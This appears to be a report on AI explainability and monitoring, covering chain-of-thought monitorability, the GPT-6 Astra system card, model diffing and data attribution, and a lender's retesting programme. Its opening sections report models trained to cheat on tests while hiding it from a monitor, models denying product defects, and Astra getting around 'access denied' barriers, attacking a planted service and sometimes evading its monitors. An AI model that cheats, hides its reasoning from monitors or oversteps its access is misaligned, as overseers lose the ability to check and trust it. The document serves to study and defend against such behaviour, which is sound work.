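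To create an extreme case for study, Anwar and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on programming tasks to pass the tests it could see while avoiding detection by a monitor. In the version they selected, 86.3 percent of the solutions were cheats, and the monitor caught only 1.4 percent of those cheats.

Reasoning can become less revealing even when no one scores it. Following earlier research, Anwar and colleagues also trained GPT-OSS-120B on invented documents about concealing product defects and about a monitor that reads chains of thought. The documents contained no examples of disguised reasoning, but the model denied a defect in 55.6 percent of the relevant conversations. The monitor detected 39.5 percent of these denials.

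Probes can also go out of date when a model is trained against them. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers trained models to satisfy a probe. The models' activations moved across the boundary of a fixed probe, and when the researchers kept updating the probe, it turned by up to about 90 degrees from its original direction. A probe therefore has to be refitted during such training, and a good score on the original probe is poor evidence that the model has improved.

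Deployers can create this problem without training a model. If the staffing firm tries 20 prompts and keeps the one whose chains of thought mention gender least often, it may have picked the prompt that best hides the influence of gender rather than one that reduces it.

### Models that write less

Every token costs money, so developers have good reason to shorten a model's chain of thought. But a shorter chain can omit steps a reader needs. When Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B to write less, its legibility and coverage scores fell.

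A change of architecture could remove the need for some of the text a model writes while reasoning. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* explains that in a recurrent design, the numbers from a later layer can go back to an earlier one for more processing. The model can then take more steps between words, and nobody can read those steps without interpretability tools.

### The case of GPT-6 Astra

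OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and reported that it was better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but harder to monitor. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report on tests and safeguards that OpenAI published with the model, gives the evidence for both claims.

For the main alignment comparison, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with each model. Another model checked the runs for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, and flagged Astra 34 times and Sol 73 times. In a separate test, each model ran into a barrier such as an "access denied" message. Sol tried to get around it in 64 percent of runs and Astra in 19 percent.

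Monitors that read only the chain of thought were less accurate for Astra than for Sol at most chain lengths. Monitors that also saw the model's actions were also less accurate for Astra. But monitors that saw only actions and final answers were more accurate for Astra, partly because its answers to some questions revealed more about what had influenced them.

Most of the decline came from shorter chains, some of them empty or nearly empty, and the gap narrowed when the chains were longer. The gap remained in two tests, where a change to the prompt affected Astra's answers but the reason given in the chain seemed unrelated to the change. The staffing firm's example shows the same pattern: a man's name affects the summary, but the only reason given in the chain is his football captaincy.

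The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also tested Astra. It estimated that Astra could solve half of 30.9-minute mathematics problems without writing any reasoning, while Sol could solve half of 3.6-minute problems. The institute warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its figure.

Astra was also better than Sol at following instructions about how to write its chain of thought, such as using only lowercase letters. For chains of roughly 1,000 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9 percent of the time and Sol 16.1 percent. OpenAI considers this ability undesirable because a model that can control its written reasoning could also make it misleading. When testers instructed Astra to avoid its monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

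The alignment results depend on monitorability because OpenAI judged the replayed coding tasks partly by the chain of thought. A less revealing chain could therefore reduce the number of flags even if behaviour did not change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old model misbehaves 1,000 times and a monitor catches 60 percent of the cases, while a new model misbehaves 600 times and the monitor catches 30 percent. Flags fall by 70 percent, from 600 to 180, although misbehaviour falls by only 40 percent.

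This can't account for all of Astra's improvement, because some tests measured what the model did. In one, OpenAI planted a vulnerable service outside the assigned task, and Sol attacked it in 55.4 percent of runs while Astra never did. But on the coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 percent of cases, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol, so Astra may behave differently in ordinary use.

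The cause of the decline is unclear. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) cites a report by The Information that part of Astra uses a recurrent design. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues responded that OpenAI had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible. Several of the experts Kahn cited worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

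The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reported that OpenAI was confident architecture had not caused the lower monitorability. The system card makes a narrower claim, that OpenAI is "quite confident" architecture doesn't explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. OpenAI is also fairly confident that training put no significant direct pressure on the chain's content. It found that the greater control accompanied a greater ability to work without written reasoning, but is still investigating why.

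Deployers may lose even more information than OpenAI. In tests, the UK institute found that up to 80 percent of the reasoning summaries were missing on long tasks. A firm that counted suspicious summaries would have recorded fewer for that reason alone.

### Training for monitorability

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, published in October 2026, Anwar and colleagues tried to reverse this kind of decline. They also turned the chain of thought into a training target, but they rewarded it for being informative about the output, not for pleasing a monitor. For one prompt *x*, the model writes *n* chains of thought, each followed by an output. The reward for chain *z*ᵢ with output *o*ᵢ is

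rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) × [log p(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log((1/n) Σₖ p(oᵢ | x, zₖ))]

where |*o*ᵢ| is the length of the output in tokens. Suppose there are two chains and a one-token output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.2 after the other. The average is 0.5, so the reward is log(0.8 / 0.5), or about 0.47. If the output is equally likely after both chains, the reward is 0, because reading the chain doesn't help anyone predict it.

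The model could also earn this reward by inventing a private code, so the training limits how much the outputs that follow a given chain can differ from the original model's. The training also focuses on the least informative chains.

The researchers tested the method on three models whose reasoning they had deliberately made less informative:

| Model and damage | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
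| GPT-OSS-120B, trained to write shorter chains | Loss of monitorability recovered on hard science questions | – | 56.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained to avoid a monitor | Cheats that the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trained on documents about concealment | Denials that the monitor caught | 39.5% | 93.1% |

The first model kept 80.2 percent of the savings from its shorter chains. The Qwen model's rate of cheating fell from 86.3 to 26.6 percent, and GPT-OSS-120B denied defects in 24.5 percent of conversations instead of 55.6 percent.

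The claim in the paper's abstract that the method recovers "most or all" of the lost monitorability is too strong. On competition mathematics, the method recovered only 23.6 percent of the loss for GPT-OSS-120B, and the monitor still missed most of the Qwen model's remaining cheats.

The method also helped an undamaged model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. On the HarmBench safety test, one monitor's accuracy at predicting from partial chains whether the response would be unsafe rose from 60.5 to 70.2 percent, with safe and unsafe responses weighted equally. A probe's accuracy rose from 71.4 to 80.2 percent. Gains on two other safety tests were smaller. In GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, more chains contained a step that changed the likely answer, but the increases were small compared with the uncertainty.

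These models are much smaller than Astra, and the experiments don't show whether the gains would persist after later training or help with failures that arise naturally. The reward could also miss the staffing firm's problem, because it measures what the chain adds to the prompt, which already contains the applicant's name. A chain that mentions only the captaincy could make "driven" easy to predict and receive a high reward, even if the name led the model to mention the captaincy.

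## Explaining what changed between two versions of a model

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a medical chatbot recommends emergency care less often after an update. An analyst makes a heat map of one prompt for the new version, and "headache" gets the highest score, 0.40, ahead of "mild" at 0.30. In the old version, "headache" scored 0.38 and "mild" only 0.05, so the influence of "mild" grew much more, even though the new map alone suggests that "headache" is behind the new advice.

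Putting the two maps side by side doesn't explain the change. The higher score for "mild" might come from different software settings or from a side effect that any further training would have had, and it might have nothing to do with the missing advice. Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, therefore argue that researchers should explain the change itself. A comparative explanation is an account of why two versions behave differently.

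### Defining a change in behaviour

Ciaperoni and colleagues start with a behaviour and a metric *B* that measures it in each version. An intervention, such as further training or a new prompt, turns version *t* − 1 into version *t*. A behavioural shift occurs when

|*B*(version *t*) − *B*(version *t* − 1)| > ε

where ε is a threshold that depends on the metric and the use. The version before the shift is the reference model and the one after it is the updated model. The explanation has to draw on both models and on the intervention between them.

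In their invented example, a model answers medical questions, and *B* is the percentage of urgent prompts for which it tells the user to get immediate help. *B* starts at 85 percent. Fine-tuning on medical facts raises it to 90 percent, and a new prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning then lowers it to 20 percent. With a threshold of 10 points, the rise of 5 points doesn't count as a shift, but the fall of 70 does. The second step changed only the prompt, so comparing the model's weights before and after that step would show no difference.

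A rule that compares each version only with the previous one can miss a slow decline. Five updates that each lower the rate by 8 points would take it from 90 to 50 percent without any single drop crossing the threshold. A developer should therefore also compare each new version with a fixed older one.

### Ten requirements and a placebo

Ciaperoni and colleagues set out ten requirements in four groups:

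| Group | Requirement | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparability | Aligned measurement | The same prompts, settings and features for both versions |
| | Localisation | The layers, components or parts of the input where the change lies |
| | Contrastive relevance | Differences that accompany the shift, not ones that also occur when behaviour stays the same |
| Validity | Robustness | The same result with reworded prompts and repeated training runs |
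| | Specificity | Evidence that this intervention caused the difference, rather than training in general |
| Actionability | Causal verifiability | A claim that an experiment on the model could refute |
| | Operability | Something people can change to correct the behaviour with few side effects |
| Monitoring | Onset | The point in the series of versions where the cause first appears |
| | Traceability | A link from each claim to the data, prompts and settings behind it |
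| | Clarity | Wording that suits the reader and separates correlations from tested causes |

A deployer with only API access can still compare the two versions on matched prompts, repeat its tests with rewordings and state the limits of its findings. It can't examine the model's layers, and it depends on the developer for versions saved during training.

To show that a change in a model is specific to harmful training data, researchers need a placebo control, as in a drug trial. Any further training changes a model in many ways, whatever the data contains. For example, a chatbot that learns to write short answers may stop recommending an ambulance simply because it writes less. Researchers can check for this by giving another copy of the reference model the same training on harmless data. If that copy changes in the same way, the harmful data is probably not the cause.

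In one test, Ciaperoni and colleagues added "but it's probably something serious" to urgent prompts, and a Llama model recommended urgent care more often. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, the model hardly responded to the added words, but a placebo model fine-tuned on creative writing didn't respond significantly either. The test therefore doesn't show that the bad advice taught the model to ignore warnings. It doesn't rule out a specific effect of the bad advice either, since the difference between the two fine-tuned models could plausibly be anywhere from −13 to +8 points.

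*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) applies a similar idea to a model's features. Its comparison cancels out changes that come only from the subject of the training data, leaving those linked to the harmful content.

### The medical experiment

In their main experiment, Ciaperoni and colleagues caused a real shift by fine-tuning a small Qwen model, with half a billion weights, on medical advice that played down symptoms and discouraged people from getting help. The placebo model received the same kind of training on correct advice. On 93 urgent prompts, the original model recommended urgent care 29.0 percent of the time and the updated model 10.8 percent. The placebo's rate was 36.6 percent, a rise that could be due to chance. The bad advice therefore caused the fall, rather than medical fine-tuning in general.

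The researchers applied integrated gradients to both models with the same prompts and subtracted the scores to see which words had gained influence. On one prompt, "headache" had the highest score in the updated model, but "mild" had gained the most, and did so in all three repeats of the training. The researchers call this evidence correlational. A direct test would be to delete "mild" and see whether the advice to get help returned.

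They then looked for the layer where the models differed, using linear CKA, which measures whether prompts that have similar activations in one model also have similar activations in the other. The models matched closely in the early layers and differed most in the third-to-last of 24. Linear CKA doesn't show what the difference means or whether it affects the answers.

The researchers therefore tested the layer by activation patching, using activations from the other version of the model instead of from another prompt. When they gave the updated model the reference model's activations at that layer, its urgent-care rate rose from 10.8 to 22.6 percent, reversing almost two-thirds of the drop. The reverse patch lowered the reference model's rate from 29.0 to 10.8 percent. Patching an early layer had no significant effect, and patching the late layer did not raise the placebo's rate.

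These tests are good evidence that the layer carries the change, but not that the change starts there. Activations near the end of a model already contain much of the coming output, so inserting old ones will tend to restore the old behaviour wherever the change began. In three larger models, linear CKA pointed to the last layer, where a patch would trivially copy the old output. The researchers switched to an adjusted measure, but still needed some judgement to find the right layer. They used the top-ranked layer in only one of the three models. In another, patching the top-ranked layer garbled some of the text, and in the third it was again the last layer.

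The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on both versions of the small model, with mixed results. Fine-tuning weakened a feature labelled "Acute injuries, burns and toxic exposures" and strengthened "Diet and long-term risk reduction", which fits the worse advice. But it also strengthened "Poisoning, overdose and traumatic injury emergencies", which doesn't. The researchers based each label on only ten prompts. Of the 20 features that changed most, eight had weakened, and none of these was among the updated model's 20 most active features, so examining the updated model alone could not have revealed this weakening.

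Ciaperoni and colleagues collected the results in a transition report, which a release committee could use to hold back an update and an auditor could check later. It identifies both versions and the intervention, gives the size of the shift, and labels the findings on words and layers as correlational and the patching result as causal. It recommends better training data or steering the late layer as a remedy. It describes the steered answers as safer but gives no urgent-care rate for them, so the evidence for this remedy is weaker than the evidence for the layer's role in the shift. It lists when the shift began as an open question, because the researchers did not examine versions saved during training. The report maps its evidence to laws in the EU, California and China without claiming to satisfy them.

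### One dictionary for two models

If an update is small, a single sparse autoencoder can describe both versions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used one at OpenAI to study emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. After fine-tuning on bad advice about a narrow subject, such as car maintenance, the model also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions.

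Wang and colleagues ranked 2.1 million features by how much their activity rose after fine-tuning, then steered the model with the top 1,000. They kept the ten that most strongly controlled the malicious answers. The most powerful, which they named "toxic persona", was most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. Amplifying it in the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned models reduced them. The researchers call this a relatively easy case, because they already knew what behaviour to look for and the fine-tuning was brief.

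A larger update can change the activations too much for one ordinary autoencoder. A crosscoder learns a shared list of features but gives each feature two patterns, one for the old model and one for the new:

*h*(old) ≈ Σⱼ *f*ⱼ *d*ⱼ(old) + *b*(old)

*h*(new) ≈ Σⱼ *f*ⱼ *d*ⱼ(new) + *b*(new)

Here *f*ⱼ is how active feature *j* is, the same in both lines, and *d*ⱼ is its pattern in each model. Training minimises the reconstruction errors plus a penalty:

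λ Σⱼ *f*ⱼ (‖*d*ⱼ(old)‖ + ‖*d*ⱼ(new)‖)

If a feature's pattern in the old model shrinks to zero, the feature seems to exist only in the new model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that the sparsity penalty can produce such features artificially in two ways, so they may not be concepts the model learned in the update, which is what researchers had hoped.

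The first is shrinkage. If a feature has an activity of 2, its pattern in the old model has a length of 0.1, and λ is 0.5, then keeping that pattern adds 0.5 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.1 to the penalty. Dropping it adds only about (2 × 0.1)² = 0.04 to the squared error, so training drops it even though the old model also has the concept.

The second is decoupling. A crosscoder can represent a concept that both models have, such as refusing a request, with one shared feature or with a separate copy for each model. The penalty is the same either way, so training doesn't discourage the copies, each of which then looks unique to its model.

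Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of a small Gemma model. The standard crosscoder found 3,176 features that seemed unique to the chat version, but most of them also helped to describe the base model's activations. The remedy, BatchTopK, replaces the penalty with a limit on how many features can be active. This limit does not directly shrink weak patterns, and duplicate features count towards it. With BatchTopK, most of the features that seemed unique to the chat version really were, including one that responds when a user states something false.

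The researchers tested whether these features mattered by adding them to the base model's activations and running the result through the chat model's remaining layers. For the first nine tokens of an answer, the half of the features that looked most specific to the chat model closed 50 percent of the gap in predictions, and the other half closed 6 percent. Over full answers, the complete dictionary closed only 59 percent. The test added the features to the base model's activations but didn't remove them from the chat model's. The method also can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that has become active in new situations.

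Later crosscoders reserve some features for differences between the models. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) does this because ordinary crosscoders tend to overlook the small changes that narrow fine-tuning causes. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared models with different designs, which matters when a supplier replaces a model entirely. They found a feature in Qwen3-8B for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party, and steering it switched censorship on and off. In tests with known answers, their method found more of the real differences than a standard crosscoder but usually produced more false positives.

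Built-in concept names don't guarantee a clear explanation either. Ciaperoni and colleagues gave Steerling-8B, the model with named concepts, three examples of overconfident diagnosis, and its answers became more confident. The concepts that shifted most included "Lumbar spine health issues" and "Public sector governance strategies", which hardly explain the increase in confidence.

Many of these experiments may also be too easy. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows that training on a single subject changes a model's activations even on the first few words of unrelated text. An AI agent that could see these differences was more than twice as good at identifying the purpose of the training as agents that could only chat with the models. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the traces. An ordinary update covers many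 subjects, so its effects are probably harder to find than the effects of training only on bad medical advice.

### Moving activations between versions

Patching between versions of a model can measure behaviour without generating new answers. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) computes the difference between the log-probabilities of a preferred and a rejected answer, then replaces one layer's activations with those from the other version and computes the difference again.

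*KV-Cache Patching* (2026) gave a base model the results a fine-tuned model had stored while reading the prompt (its KV cache). This was enough to make the base model behave like the fine-tuned one for conventions and general dispositions, but new capabilities mostly required the fine-tuned weights to write the answer. A change in a chatbot's manner may therefore come from how the new version reads the prompt, and could appear even if the old weights wrote the answer.

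A change can occur in different places in different models. *Represented but misread* reports that copying the activations at a text's words from one checkpoint of OLMo 2 to another carried over none of the difference between the checkpoints. In Apertus, another open model, copying them into the base model carried over 22 to 46 percent of the difference in the early layers.

A patched model can also behave unlike either original model. In Apertus, the base model scored 0.43 on the researchers' measure and the fine-tuned model scored −0.04. When the base model received the fine-tuned model's activations from after the text, its score fell as low as −0.48, far below the fine-tuned model's score, which it was supposed to approach. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) cites earlier warnings that patching can put a model into unnatural states or open pathways that it doesn't normally use.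 According to *Weight Patching* (2026), patching activations shows where information takes effect, which may not be where training changed the weights.

### Tracing a change to training data

Ciaperoni and colleagues also searched the fine-tuning data for examples that had pushed their model towards a particular bad answer. The top match described possible symptoms of a heart attack and advised the reader to relax. This example is a plausible cause, but they did not check by retraining the model without such examples.

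Xiao and Aranguri (2026) retrained a model in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, which studied OLMo 2 before and after a stage of training on 378,341 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. After this stage, the model sometimes complied with a harmful request if it ended with a harmless instruction, such as "no more than 50 words". The earlier version had almost always refused such requests. Nobody had planted this fault, and the researchers discovered it by grouping changes in behaviour with similar training pairs.

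To trace it, they ran both versions' answers to a prompt *p* through the earlier model and subtracted the average activations *ā*. They did the same for the two answers in each training pair:

*v* = *ā*(*p*, new answer) − *ā*(*p*, old answer)

*u* = *ā*(*q*, preferred answer) − *ā*(*q*, rejected answer)

where *q* is the prompt in the training pair. They averaged *v* over 150 prompts that triggered the fault. A pair's score is the cosine of the angle between this average and *u*, so it is high if the pair pushed the model in the direction in which its behaviour changed.

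The highest-scoring pairs were mostly harmful requests with reversed labels, so training rewarded the answer that complied. When Xiao and Aranguri removed the top 30,000 pairs and repeated the training, the rate of harmful answers fell from 7.6 to 2.9 percent. Swapping the labels of those pairs instead reduced it to 1.7 percent. Removing 30,000 random pairs lowered it only to 6.7 percent, but swapping random labels lowered it to 5.0 percent, so part of the improvement from swapping depended little on which pairs were chosen.

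This is stronger evidence than patching alone because the researchers changed the suspected cause and reran training. However, it covers only one fault in one family of models, and the method requires the training data and the earlier checkpoint, which few developers publish.

### Foreseeing a shift before training

Chen, Arditi and three colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 to try to predict how fine-tuning will change a model. A persona vector is a direction in the model's activations that represents a character trait, such as flattery or a tendency to make things up. Researchers can find it by taking the average activation for answers that show the trait and subtracting the average for answers that don't. Before fine-tuning, a developer can run the proposed training data through the model and measure how far the activations point in that direction.

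Xiao and Aranguri report that this measurement correlated strongly with how much the trait changed after training. Chen, Arditi and colleagues also used the vectors to limit such changes. But a persona vector can flag only a trait that somebody has thought to look for, so it would probably not have revealed OLMo 2's odd response to formatting instructions.

Some persona vectors still work after further training or in a different model. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), vectors from early in pretraining still steered the finished OLMo-3 assistant. Jiralerspong and Bricken translated a vector for flattery from Llama to Qwen, where it had a similar effect. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), which uses persona vectors to audit open models, leaves open whether its map of traits still holds after fine-tuning. Even if a vector still steers a model, it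 may no longer measure the trait accurately.

Wang and colleagues' toxic persona feature gave a later warning, after training but before ordinary tests detected a problem. Its activity rose when only 5 percent of the training examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. For health advice, the score did not rise until 25 percent of the examples were bad, and for computer code, it did not rise until 75 percent were bad. To use this warning, a developer would have to know which of the 2.1 million features to watch.

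### When ordinary tests are enough

A behavioural regression test gives both versions the same prompts and compares their answers. It requires fewer resources than any of these methods and works through an API. In the medical experiment, counting recommendations in three models was enough to establish the shift and show that the bad advice had caused it. The developer could have withdrawn the update without examining any activations.

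Such tests can go beyond known faults. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe how two versions' answers to 1,000 real prompts differed. Its descriptions predicted differences on new prompts about as well as descriptions from a method based on sparse autoencoder features. For example, both methods found that a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables, and a count confirmed that the share of answers containing them had risen from 0.7 to 13.9 percent.

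Simple methods can even find the cause. Xiao and Aranguri also had a language model rate the toxicity of the training answers, then removed the 30,000 pairs it rated most toxic. Harmful answers fell to 3.6 percent, close to the 2.9 percent they got using activations. When they removed only 3,000 pairs, the toxicity ratings worked better than activations, but cost about $500 rather than $30.

Ciaperoni and colleagues reply that tests show what changed and when, but not why, which leaves developers to fix faults by trial and error. They add that a model may pass an audit and then fail after a minor update. Kempf and colleagues provide some support for this. They examined a Gemma model that had learned during fine-tuning to assume its user was a woman. Neither of the methods they compared found the assumption, because it never showed up in the answers they collected. They think access to the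 model's internals might have revealed it, but did not test this. Ciaperoni and colleagues also claim that explanations help to predict future shifts, but they did not test this in their experiment, where they explained a shift they had already measured.

When a new version fails a test, going back to the old one is usually the better choice if it is still available and the update brought little benefit. Knowing the cause is more useful when the update also brought improvements. The training that caused OLMo 2's fault also raised its score on a mathematics test from 53.8 to 72.5 percent. Going back would have lost that gain. Xiao and Aranguri instead retrained the model without the 30,000 suspect pairs, and it scored 72.9 percent.

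## What an ongoing explainability programme consists of

In an ongoing explainability programme, an organisation keeps records of its AI system and how it behaves, repeats tests when the system changes and acts on the results. Xiao and Aranguri could repair OLMo 2 because they had its training data, its earlier checkpoint and a measured rate of harmful answers. An organisation that starts investigating only when something goes wrong may find that the supplier has withdrawn the old version and that nobody recorded how it behaved.

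NIST's recommendation to use explanation techniques in continuous improvement leaves the procedure to each organisation. A workable one has eight steps:

1. List the people who need an explanation and what each of them has to decide.
2. Choose a method for each group, given the organisation's access to the model.
3. Record baselines by running tests on a fixed set of inputs before launch.
4. Log explanations together with the versions of the model, prompt and filters.
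5. Set triggers for a retest, such as a model update, a new use, an incident or a complaint.
6. Retest with the same inputs and settings.
7. Repair what failed, then test the repair on new inputs.
8. Report the result to the people who rely on the explanations.

### A lender that has only an API

Suppose a lender sends each 40-page loan file to a supplier's model, which returns a one-page summary. A loan officer reads the summary and decides whether to approve the loan. All the numbers in this example are invented.

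The loan officer has to check statements such as "income has been stable for three years", so the lender has the model link each statement to a passage in the file. A refused applicant needs to know the main reasons for the decision and what part the summary played in it. The lender's engineer needs to know which part of a file or prompt leads to a faulty statement, and an auditor needs results from many files.

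*Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025), a guide from Canada's Vector Institute, describes how a bank might fit explanations into a loan officer's routine. The officer compares the explanation with the usual criteria, decides whether to follow the system's recommendation, and records how the explanation influenced the decision. Without that record, the lender couldn't tell a refused applicant whether the explanation had affected the decision.

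The supplier returns only text, which rules out gradients and probes. The lender settles on three tests that need nothing more:

| Test | What it checks | Result in January | Fails if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare 1,000 statements with the linked passages | Whether the file supports the summary | 97% supported | Below 95% |
| Delete the linked passage behind each of 200 statements and generate the summary again | Whether the statement depended on that passage | Statement disappears in 88% of cases, compared with 15% after deleting a random passage: a gap of 73 points | Gap below 60 points |
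| Show officers summaries with 100 planted errors | Whether officers can use the links to catch mistakes | 71 caught | Fewer than 60 caught |

The size of each test limits how strict its threshold can be. If the true rate of supported statements stays at 97 percent and the lender checks only 100 statements, the result will fall below 95 percent by chance in about one retest out of twelve. With 1,000 statements, this would almost never happen.

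For every summary, the lender logs the supplier's model version, its own prompt version, the filter settings, the output and the links. It stores a reference to the loan file instead of another copy because the file contains a lot of personal data. It also runs the same 20 files every week, in case the supplier changes the model without changing the model's name. The other triggers for retesting are the four in the list. For example, the lender would retest if it began to use the summaries for business loans.

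In May the supplier announces a new version, and the lender retests before switching. The files support 96.8 percent of the statements and officers catch 69 of the planted errors, so the new version passes on both measures. But when the engineer deletes the linked passages, only 58 percent of the statements disappear, compared with 17 percent for random passages. The gap has fallen to 41 points, so the new version fails this test, although its summaries are about as accurate as before.

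The engineer examines the 84 statements that remained. Many come from files sent by mortgage brokers, which open with a cover note about the applicant's finances. When she deletes both the cover note and the linked passage, 61 of the 84 disappear. The new model can evidently take a statement from either the note or the passage.

This is a problem because a broker usually earns a commission only if the loan goes through. An officer who follows the link finds a payslip and assumes the statement came from it, when the model may have repeated the broker's claim. The mistake would be harmless if the payslip and the broker's claim agreed, but the officer would have no warning if they differed.

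The lender keeps the January version while the supplier still offers it. If that version had been gone, officers would have had to check income and debts on broker files by hand. The fix is to remove cover notes from the files before sending them. The engineer tests this on 100 files that she hadn't used to find the cause, and the gap returns to 70 points. Three of the new summaries lack the purpose of the loan, which had appeared only in the note, so the lender adds that field to its own form. It tells officers in two sentences what has changed, and puts the failed test, the suspected cause and the new results in the record for auditors.

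If the new version had been in use, the lender would also have had to review the broker loans that officers had decided with its help. The lender still doesn't know why the new model relies more on cover notes. The next update could rely on another part of the file, which is one reason to keep running the deletion test after the repair.

### A developer that has the weights

When a model behaves unexpectedly, a developer can look for the cause inside the model and in its training data. Anthropic did this when early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated the problem using natural language autoencoders, which turn the model's activations into text descriptions.

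In one conversation, the user wrote in English and mentioned vodka, and the model replied in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker. The word "vodka" did not seem to be the trigger, because the descriptions mentioned Russian before the word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

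The researchers then examined five conversations, each of which switched to a different language, and counted how often the descriptions mentioned a language. Mentions of the reply's language appeared well before the model wrote anything in it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero, so the autoencoder was probably not naming languages at random.

The pattern suggested that someone might have translated foreign prompts into English for training but left the answers in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to look for hints of the user's "real" language in English text. The researchers searched the training data and found such pairs.

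Anthropic says in its summary that the autoencoders helped its researchers discover the data that caused the problem. The paper says, more cautiously, that the data corroborated the hypothesis. The evidence for the diagnosis is good because a prediction about the training data proved correct. The decisive test would be to remove the faulty pairs, repeat the training and count the language switches again, as Xiao and Aranguri did for OLMo 2's fault. The case therefore shows in detail how researchers traced a symptom to a probable cause, but it is a weaker example of a full cycle of repair and retest. Anthropic also made the language switching public by including it among the case studies in the model's system card.

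A customer with only API access could have reported the Russian replies and added "answer in English" to its prompt. That might have hidden the symptom, but the customer could not have found the training examples. Even Anthropic calls the autoencoder method impractical for large-scale monitoring during training. A developer would need less resource-intensive tests to notice a fault and could then use the autoencoders to investigate it.

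### A bank that runs an open model

Deployers that run open models themselves can also monitor the models' activations. The Risk.net podcast *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026) introduces two Barclays analysts who monitor AI with mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations.

In a paper posted in May 2026, Tatsat and Shater tried to predict when an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) would misuse a tool. According to gentic.news, they combined sparse autoencoders with linear probes that read the model's activations before it acts. A "tool-need" probe assesses whether a tool is needed, and a "tool-risk" probe sorts tool calls into three risk tiers. A bank could use the tool-risk probe to hold risky payment instructions for human review.

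The analysts trained the probes on an NVIDIA dataset of tool calls and tested the method on two open models, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B. Their work shows that a bank's own staff can build such monitors. It does not show how many real failures the monitors would catch in a bank's systems, or how many false alarms they would raise. A bank that adopted the method would need to compare it with a simple classifier, since sparse autoencoders did poorly at detection in the AxBench comparison. It would also have to refit or recalibrate the probes after each update.

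### Explainability debt

Three proposals from 2026 try to turn this kind of upkeep into a formal system. The most elaborate is by Pathak (2026), in *TRACE*. He defines explainability debt as the share of a system's decisions that it can't explain to a required standard. Each explanation gets a quality score between 0 and 1:

Q = 0.5 × confidence + 0.3 × agreement + 0.2 × stability

Confidence is the share of the variation in a prediction that the eight most important inputs account for. Agreement measures how similarly two explanation methods rank the inputs: SHAP, which estimates Shapley scores, and LIME, which fits a local surrogate. Stability measures whether similar decisions get similar explanations from week to week. A decision that scores 0.8 for confidence, 0.6 for agreement and 0.9 for stability gets a total of 0.76, just above Pathak's limit of 0.75. If agreement fell to 0.5, the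 total would be 0.73 and the decision would count as debt.

None of these components tests whether the explanation accurately describes the model. Two methods can agree because they share a weakness, and a false explanation can be stable. The lender's links would have looked stable in May because the model was still citing payslips.

TRACE adds six more tools to the score, including tools for forecasting when the debt will cross a limit, checking the highest-risk decisions separately and choosing a remedy, from restricting the system to replacing it. Pathak reports a real case, which the other two proposals lack. He followed a fraud detector at an unnamed financial firm for a year. Its accuracy stayed at 98.46 percent, but the debt score rose from 0.11 to 0.23 by the day of a regulatory audit. He says the trend had predicted the failure six months earlier.

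The published numbers don't support that claim. A rise from 0.11 to 0.23 over 51 weeks is about 0.0024 a week, but Pathak gives a trend of 0.008. At 0.008 a week, the score of 0.17 in week 26 would have reached the limit of 0.25 by week 36, not in week 50 as he projected. The score never reached the limit, and was 0.23 on audit day. The paper also says that nobody was measuring the decline, but elsewhere says that tracking began at launch and raised an alert in week 26.

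The finding about large transactions has a similar problem. Pathak writes that transactions above $10,000 were 12 percent of the volume but accounted for 0.18 of the 0.23. Even if all of them had failed, they could have contributed only 0.12. The weekly samples deliberately oversampled large transactions, which may explain the figure. If so, 0.23 is not the share of all decisions that the firm couldn't explain.

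The case also involved a classifier. Pathak leaves language models for future work because their varying outputs would require a different measure of agreement. He is the sole author and has applied for a patent on parts of the framework, so an independent test would be especially valuable.

His advice to check high-stakes cases separately is still sound. Suppose a fifth of the lender's files came from brokers, and the gap in the deletion test was only 10 points for those files and 75 points for the rest. The overall gap would have been 62 points, and the update would have passed.

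### The explanation delta

Morgan (2026) proposes logging an explanation at the time of each decision, together with the model version, the input and the policies in force. Morgan regards the explanation delta, the change in these explanations from one version to the next, as an early sign of changes in behaviour that ordinary performance figures may miss.

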